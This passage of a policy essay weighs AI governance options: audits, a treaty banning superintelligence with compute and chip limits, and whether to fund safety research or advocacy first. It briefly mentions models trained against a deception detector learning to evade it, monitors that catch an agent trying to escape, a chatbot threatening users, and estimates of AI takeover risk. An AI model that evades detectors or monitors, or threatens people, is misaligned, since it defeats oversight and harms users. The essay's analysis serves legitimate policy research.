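How hard an audit will be depends on what auditors have to judge. They can already check whether a company did what it said it would do, for example whether it ran a test before releasing a model and reported the result to its board. Anthropic has promised to commission a review of this kind about once a year, covering procedure and not substantive outcomes. Judging whether a model is safe is much harder, for the same reasons that make a safety case hard to write. If a law is vague about which kind of audit it requires, companies will probably choose auditors who check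 only procedure.

The review by METR and Redwood suggests that skilled outsiders can do useful work between those extremes. The reviewers found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems even though there was no agreed standard method. But they could not certify that they had found every weakness, so a law requiring such a certificate would require more than they could provide.

Good auditors are also scarce. Anthropic says its reviewers should understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, have no financial interest in the company, and not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. Organisations have little reason to train such people until they are sure someone will hire them. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could show these organisations there is demand by committing to work with them. A legal deadline does the same for a whole industry. Suppliers of exhaust devices in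 California also needed assured customers.

### A ban until superintelligence is safe

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Like California's nuclear moratorium, the proposal combines a technical condition with a political one, so a scientific breakthrough alone would not end the ban.

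The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has drafted a treaty to implement such a ban. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system, or make it reliably pursue what people intend. They conclude that governments should stop its development until someone knows how, possibly for decades. They reject licensing because a regulator would not know how to align such a system either.

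The draft limits training runs by the number of calculations they use. Governments would ban runs above 10²⁴ calculations, and would have to approve and monitor runs above 10²². The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ to train its R1 model, so the ban would cover new models trained at that scale. People could keep using existing models. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

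Under the chip limit, 16 H100s would do roughly 8 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second in practice. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ per second at full speed, and developers might get half of that.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²² calculations | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | about two weeks | about four years |
| 1,000 | about six hours | about 23 days |

Someone with the largest unmonitored cluster the treaty allows could therefore pass the lower threshold in two weeks without permission, but would need years to reach the higher one. Inspectors would mainly have to find clusters of hundreds or thousands of chips. These clusters are expensive and use a lot of electricity, and only a few companies can make the chips. Scher and colleagues propose finding the clusters through supply records, intelligence work, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. Inspectors would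 need physical access to the chips at first, but tamper-resistant hardware could later replace some visits.

The treaty's ban on certain research is the hardest part to check. If training became three times as efficient every year, then after two years a permitted run of 10²⁴ calculations would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. Governments would therefore have to restrict research on more efficient training methods as well as large training runs. A few people can do some of that research on ordinary computers, and inspectors would find it about as hard to detect as work on biological weapons.

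Developers could comply with the treaty without solving alignment, because they would only have to refrain from training. Alignment would have to be solved before the ban could end. Governments would need a way to verify compliance from the beginning. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a preliminary paper from MIRI, suggests that governments build the ability to halt AI development before they decide whether to use it. Research on verification could therefore help even those who expect alignment research to take too long.

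The treaty would also remove the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise, because competitors would have to stop too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They want the United States and China to lead the agreement and press other countries to join, with sanctions if necessary.

Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely, or that developers will learn to control it as they build it, would find these drawbacks far too great. Scher and colleagues think the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though advances in AI could make it less effective. They say the political will to adopt it is missing.

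## Whether to fund technical safety research first: the dispute of 2024 to 2026

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes. He said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had written to him opposing the bill, partly because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Their objection was that the danger was unproven, while the feasibility thesis is about whether anyone can remove it. Both arguments support funding research before writing rules.

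People who want AI regulation disagree about that advice. Some think officials would act if they had workable techniques. Others think the techniques are good enough to start using, but that hardly any officials are trying to.

### The case for starting early

Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulations*, argues that good rules for a new technology depend on sustained, independent research. His example is car safety, where crash tests expose weaknesses in the latest designs, and standards follow. He proposes an international AI research initiative and compares two models for it, CERN (the European particle physics laboratory) and the IPCC (which reviews climate science for governments). He considers the IPCC more feasible while relations between the major powers are poor.

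The car analogy is weaker than it looks, because American regulators ordered carmakers to protect passengers automatically before the regulators had properly specified the crash-test dummy. The IPCC reviews research rather than inventing techniques, so a similar body for AI might persuade governments that a danger is real but would not give them a way to inspect a data centre. The International AI Safety Report, produced by more than 100 experts, already does something similar.

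A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong makes a narrower case, for an organisation that would ask policymakers which rules they would adopt if the technology existed, have technical researchers work on that technology, and bring back the result as a policy proposal. The author argues that think tanks now explain existing research to officials, but nobody directs new research towards the rules officials already want. The post's precedents are the study of factory-gate inspections before the INF Treaty and Vela Uniform, though Vela Uniform in fact followed the first test ban talks.

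The best argument for funding technical safety research first is timing. Researchers need years to develop and test a technique, while a government's interest can fade in months. *FAR.AI Launches Inaugural Technical Innovations for AI Policy Conference* (2025) reports that speakers in Washington said governments had about 1,000 days to set up effective rules, a period that would end in early 2028. If a technique takes four years to develop, it won't be ready in time if work starts only when ministers ask for it.

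A demonstrated method can also make a rule cheaper to follow. Suppose legislators will accept a safety rule that costs the industry up to $100 million a year. They will reject a rule that costs $500 million with today's methods, but accept it if research cuts the cost to $50 million. Reuel and colleagues call for targeted research to put current regulatory proposals into effect, and they worry that some policies favour large, established companies. A cheap method reduces that problem because small companies can afford it.

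The LessWrong author admits the plan could fail. Governments employed many of the physicists who worked on nuclear weapons, but private companies employ most leading AI researchers, so officials may not know enough to ask for the right thing. Researchers who start before anyone has drafted a rule may also solve a problem that the eventual rule doesn't address.

### Making models safe, or checking that someone has

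"Technical safety research" covers two kinds of work. Some researchers try to make models safe, for example by training them to refuse dangerous requests or by building monitors that catch an agent trying to escape. Success would let developers comply with stricter rules. Other researchers look for ways to check compliance, such as locating chips or proving which model a company is running, which would let outsiders catch a developer that breaks a rule. The work overlaps, since a developer and an inspector can use the same test for dangerous abilities.

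Companies have some commercial reason to pay for safety training, because customers dislike models that misbehave. They have much less reason to pay for tools that would help an inspector catch them breaking rules. Public and charitable money should therefore make more difference to checking than to safety training. Work on ozone loss was divided in a similar way, with public agencies paying for the science while chemical companies developed substitutes for the chemicals responsible.

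Some of the largest recent funding programmes have priorities other than enforcement. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research, much of it on understanding models and controlling their behaviour. That July the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment and control. The European Commission's programme was the smallest of these three, though they are only part of the field. It offered contracts worth about €9 million in 2025 for work, such as tests and risk models, that would help it enforce the AI Act.

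### Practices that companies leave unused

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that an additional hour or euro now does more good when spent on advocacy than on research. His main evidence is that companies don't use the safety practices they already know. In ratings by the French nonprofit SaferAI, Anthropic scored highest, at 35 percent, while a company that adopted every good practice found anywhere in the industry would have scored 59 percent.

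SaferAI rates the documents in which companies describe how they manage catastrophic risks. It uses 65 criteria and scores each from 0 percent, if the document does not mention it, to 100 percent, for exemplary treatment (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). MLex (2025) reported in July 2025 that Anthropic had scored 35 percent. SaferAI's researchers have since published somewhat lower figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies and found a best result of 34 percent, a median of 18 percent, and a "peer ceiling" of 51 percent.

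The peer ceiling combines the best scores that any company achieved on each criterion. If there were two criteria of equal weight, one company might score 90 for outside audits and 10 for its risk committee, while another scored 10 and 90. Each would average 50, but a company that copied the better practices of both would score 90. The 40-point difference reflects practices that one company has already adopted and another could adopt.

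| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, who checks them | 20% | 75% | 55 points |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% | 33 points |
| Identification: finding possible dangers | 16% | 47% | 31 points |
| Analysis: how much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 28% | 11 points |

The table supports Segerie on governance and gives the other side some support on analysis. Only G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, had a proper management committee for AI risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Banks have had such committees and auditors for decades, so AI companies could set them up without waiting for research funding. Governance accounts for about two fifths of the total gap in the table.

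In analysis, the best practices combined score only 28 percent. No company scored above 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, and most described safeguards against losing control of a model as open research questions. But a low combined score does not prove that a technique is missing, because a company could state today that it will accept no more than a given chance of a given number of deaths, even though it could not yet measure that chance well. Stelling and colleagues suggest that analysis is weak both because some methods are immature and because nobody has adopted others that are feasible.

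The scores are limited because they measure what companies promise in one document, not what they do. A promise can earn a high score even if the process behind it is poor. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the safety documentation it had promised. Companies outside the five leading AI developers earned the highest score on 24 of the 65 criteria, perhaps because they face less pressure to carry out what they promise. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework. They also accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, since the benchmark comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

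Wang, Huang and colleagues compared the public behaviour of 16 companies with eight voluntary commitments the White House obtained in 2023. The average score was 54 percent, but OpenAI scored 83, so much of what the others left undone was evidently possible. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave no company higher than a C+ overall or a D+ for preparing against existential dangers. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the voluntary system eroding before governments have replaced it.

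Segerie also quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who once thought that controlling AI would take a fundamental insight and now speaks of "a list of 40 things", none of which seems that hard. But Shlegeris has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies will find time for. When one reader doubted that known practices were sufficient, Segerie replied that he meant current and near-future models, that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and that people would find out where the known practices fail by using them.

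That reply is reasonable, but it narrows his claim. Unused practices are good evidence that a need for more research is not delaying a rule requiring those practices, but they show little about whether it is delaying a rule that would require a company to prove it could control a system far more capable than today's.

### Tools without a standard

In 2025, Adam Gleave said that AI policy lacked effective technical mechanisms. In March 2026, according to FAR.AI's summary of its London Alignment Workshop, he argued instead that the main obstacle was the lack of a shared definition of a safe AI system. Without one, companies and governments have no basis for holding each other to account. He said the field already had usable tools but was largely failing to use them.

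Gleave proposed borrowing from civil and nuclear engineering. An engineer designing a bridge uses rules of thumb that tests have confirmed, combines parts whose behaviour is known, and then tests the whole, rather than deriving everything from physics. His three criteria for an AI standard were assurance, auditability and efficiency. His examples of existing tools included several layers of defence against misuse, and probes that examine a model's internals for signs of deception.

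To produce such a standard, someone has to choose thresholds and get competitors to agree on them, and Europe's standards committees finished that work late. A larger research budget or more lobbying would not directly produce one. At the same workshop, Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain argued that technical safety research was ready for policy use, and said researchers could take part through the EU's scientific panel and advisory forum.

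One of Gleave's own examples shows why writing the standard may still need research. Stefan Heimersheim of Google DeepMind reported in London that training a model against a deception detector can teach the model to evade it. A standard that only required every model to pass such a detector could encourage companies to train models that evade it. The standard would have to control how companies use the detector as well as whether they have it.

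### Counting researchers and advocates

Segerie says there are about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI safety. The figure comes from Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. In 2025 he went through the websites of relevant organisations and counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates. He did not publish the list, partly because some organisations prefer discretion, but he was confident the true ratio was between 3 and 4.

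Green-Lowe counted people who work on AI governance (laws and institutions) and deliberately left out technical researchers, so Segerie's wording is too broad. The ratio is relevant to whether to employ another policy analyst or another lobbyist, but not directly to whether to fund another engineer. When a reader defended technical research, Green-Lowe answered that he had no complaint about it and agreed that companies would adopt most good safety ideas soon after someone invented them. He is more optimistic about such adoption than Segerie.

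He argues for changing the ratio by comparing advocates to carpenters and researchers to surveyors. A surveyor makes every carpenter on a site more productive, so one is worth having when there are a thousand carpenters. Five surveyors and one carpenter would produce a precise plan but build very few houses. If results depended on the product of the two headcounts, one more advocate would raise them by about 1.8 percent and one more researcher by about 0.5 percent.

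The comparison fits policy papers better than it fits techniques. A congressional adviser may have time for only a few papers a year, so the hundredth paper adds little. But ten more advocates could not replace a working method of locating chips, which would help every advocate.

Both men have a stake in the dispute. Green-Lowe's group had failed to win support from most of the large donors to AI safety, and he expected its staff to lose their jobs. Segerie says his think tank does the kind of work he recommends funding and tells readers to "discount accordingly". He wants at least one advocate per researcher in American AI governance, and perhaps three.

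The numbers on public debate are less tied to his interests. Segerie found that fewer than 1 percent of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI explicitly mentioned existential risks, although about 7 percent raised some form of losing control of AI. By mid-2026, about 40 members of the US Congress, or 7 percent, had publicly discussed loss of control or AI as capable as people. These figures show that few officials talk about the most extreme dangers, but not how many would vote for an ordinary rule on security or testing, which a legislator can support for other reasons.

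In a direct exchange with the LessWrong proposal's author, Segerie objected that policymakers can already commission the research they want. He cited the EU's AI Office, which had asked outside organisations for tests to help it enforce the AI Act and received many applications. (CeSIA itself works with the office on tests for manipulation.) The author replied that the example proved the need for such research, that officials should be able to request it continually instead of once per law, and that waiting for political will before starting could delay the law. Segerie conceded that researchers had not produced some useful work on the Act's Code of Practice quickly enough.

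The EU example supports each side of the dispute on a different point. Officials who had a law to enforce did find researchers to consult, so a channel between the two groups exists. But the officials asked their questions after legislators had passed the Act, and some of the answers came late.

### Safety work that slows only careful companies

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* goes further than Segerie and argues that safety research can do harm. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.) The essay rests on four premises:

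- Developers with better models improve them faster.
- Careful developers, who run more checks, improve their models more slowly than reckless ones.
- Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- Without rules, careful developers adopt more of the new safety measures than reckless ones do.

It follows that every new safety measure widens the lead of the developers who ignore it. Suppose two companies start level. The reckless one makes its models 3 times as efficient each year, while the careful one runs safety checks and manages 2.7 times. After three years, the reckless company's models are 27 times as efficient as at the start, and the careful company's about 20 times. If investors move their money to the leader, the gap grows further. A rule requiring both companies to run the checks would prevent this gap.

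The second premise is the weakest, as the essay concedes. Investors and business customers may prefer a safer company, and a serious failure may set a reckless one back by months. The leading developers also had similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety, so any handicap from being careful had not yet been decisive.

The argument also applies to only some research, and is strongest against work that discovers another expensive check. Work that makes an existing check cheaper reduces careful companies' disadvantage, and tools for outside inspectors burden no one until a government uses them. The essay itself recommends more advocacy, ideally without cutting research. It gives a good reason to want rules soon, because companies that adopt voluntary safety measures are less likely to be at a disadvantage once rules exist.

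### Multiplying two chances

A simple model helps show when each side is right. Let W be the chance that political will for a rule arrives within some period, and T the chance that the technique the rule needs is ready. If these are independent, the chance of a workable rule is W × T.

| Starting point | Chance of a workable rule | After raising T by 0.1 | After raising W by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
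| W = 0.2, T = 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| W = 0.7, T = 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

In the first row, better advocacy adds 0.06 and better research 0.02, because the technique is usually wasted when nobody wants the rule. In the second row, research adds 0.07 and advocacy 0.02. The numbers are invented, but the general pattern is that the same increase does more good when it goes to the smaller chance.

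Costs can change which option is better. In the first row, funding research would still be better if a million dollars raised T by more than three times as much as it raised W. Nobody has measured either effect for AI policy, and advocates and researchers both tend to be optimistic about the effect of their own work.

The two chances also affect each other. Research may raise W as well as T, because a convincing demonstration can persuade a hesitant official. Suppose a project raises T from 0.6 to 0.7 and W from 0.2 to 0.24. The chance of a workable rule rises to about 0.17, a gain of nearly 0.05, compared with 0.02 if W had stayed the same. To match the advocacy campaign in the table, the project would have to raise W to about 0.26.

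A rule can also produce its own technique, as the patent records for scrubbers and CFC substitutes suggest. Suppose that when the will arrives and the technique is missing, there is still a chance x that officials adopt a technology-forcing rule and companies then meet it. The chance of success becomes

W × [T + (1 − T) × x]

With W = 0.7, T = 0.2 and x = 0.25, this is 0.28, twice what the first model gave. Raising T by 0.1 through research now adds about 0.05, and raising W by 0.1 through advocacy adds 0.04, so research has lost most of its advantage. If x is above one third, advocacy is better, even though T is lower than W.

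Most of the dispute is therefore about x. It was fairly high for catalytic converters, where engineers had a known device to improve, and low for cellulosic fuel. It might be high for an AI rule that required companies to fit better classifiers, but nobody has a sound basis for estimating it for a rule that required them to prove a superintelligence harmless.

### When the opening comes first

The case for funding research first depends on time, which the model so far leaves out. Suppose a technique takes four years to develop and is then certain to work. Each year has a 20 percent chance of bringing a political opening, meaning that legislators would pass the rule that year if they had the technique. Funders can pay for the research immediately or wait until the first opening, when they will know that someone wants it.

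| Chance of an opening each year | Research starts now | Research starts at the first opening |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 74% | 42% |
| 30 percent | 88% | 67% |

Each percentage is the chance that an opening occurs within ten years while a finished technique is available. Funders who start now need an opening in the last six of those years. Those who wait for an opening before starting need a second one at least four years after the first, and often don't get it. In this example, starting early helps slightly more than an advocacy campaign that makes openings 50% more common, and doing both helps more than either alone.

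Early research loses some of this advantage if techniques go out of date. A seismograph that could detect a bomb in 1965 could still do so in 1975, but a safeguard that works on this year's AI model may fail on the next. Research on checking hardware probably stays useful longer than research on the behaviour of a particular model, because chips and data centres change more slowly than software.

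Advocacy takes time too. Segerie argues that a crisis produces a rule only if officials already understand the problem, and that a single meeting almost never changes a minister's mind. He would therefore prepare officials before a crisis, for the same reason that others would prepare techniques. Green-Lowe adds that it makes little sense to wait for the technology to settle when it is changing faster every year. His group's model legislation would have let an office update the technical thresholds. He estimated that the legislation would cost companies a total of about $1 billion a year, less than 1 percent of their 2025 revenue.

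Political will also gives researchers more time. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that the risk of AI taking control from people would fall from about 45 percent under conditions similar to today's to about 7 percent under a strong international agreement. He later revised the second figure to about 19 percent. Segerie cites the estimates to show how much political will matters, but part of the fall comes from a slowdown in which researchers could finish and apply their safety work. The estimates are personal judgements, but if they are roughly right, they support both building political will and funding safety research.

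### Rules that gather the evidence

For some rules T is already close to 1, because companies need hardly any new techniques to comply. Research can then add little to the chance of a workable rule, which depends almost entirely on W. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments should begin with such rules, since they would also produce the evidence that people like Newsom ask for.

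Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because officials who wait for evidence before requiring companies to disclose anything may never get it.

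Companies have reasons not to produce the evidence voluntarily. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company fixed the fault without publishing a report on its cause. Lawyers advise businesses not to write down dangers they notice, since an opponent could use the document in court. If the law requires every developer to keep such records, a careful company is no longer at a disadvantage for keeping them.

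Casper and colleagues list 15 measures. They differ in how much method they need.

| Measure | What a developer has to do | What is still unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Tell officials promptly about serious failures | What counts as serious |
| Registration | Notify officials of its most advanced systems | Where to set the threshold |
| Records of computing power and security | State what it uses and how it protects its models | How officials can check the answers |
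| Whistleblower protection | Refrain from punishing staff who report violations | Nothing technical |
| Independent risk assessment | Let outsiders examine its systems | What the available tests prove |
| Labelling AI-generated content | Attach metadata or watermarks | How to make the marks last |

The last two rows need research to work well, but a developer can start the others with a form and someone to fill it in. In February 2025 Casper and colleagues found incident-reporting rules in the EU, but none in the United States, Britain, Canada, China or South Korea. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

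Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) makes the same point about tests of dangerous abilities. If current tests were "no better than junk", that would be a reason not to make companies pass them, but officials could still make companies analyse their models and report the results. The government could also ask how much developers spend on cybersecurity and how many chips they use.

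Developers object that the paperwork is a burden and that the reports will be used to justify restrictions later. The burden seems modest for companies that train the largest models, since several of these companies have already promised to assess their models' risks. The worry about later restrictions is well founded, since reports of serious failures would probably lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would be evidence-based policy, because legislators would be acting on what they had learned.

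They are more suspicious of the calls for evidence. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades asking for more proof, and five of the 17 academics behind one prominent appeal for evidence-based AI policy had business affiliations that it did not disclose. The article later acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. A financial interest is a reason to examine an argument closely, but it does not make the argument wrong, and some people who ask for evidence have no such interest.

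Incident reporting has a weakness that no new technique will remove. Companies have the most reason to withhold reports of the worst incidents, because those are the most likely to bring stricter rules. An AI agency would need staff to read the reports and protection for employees who know what is missing. It would also need penalties that it actually imposes, unlike those for unreported clinical trials.
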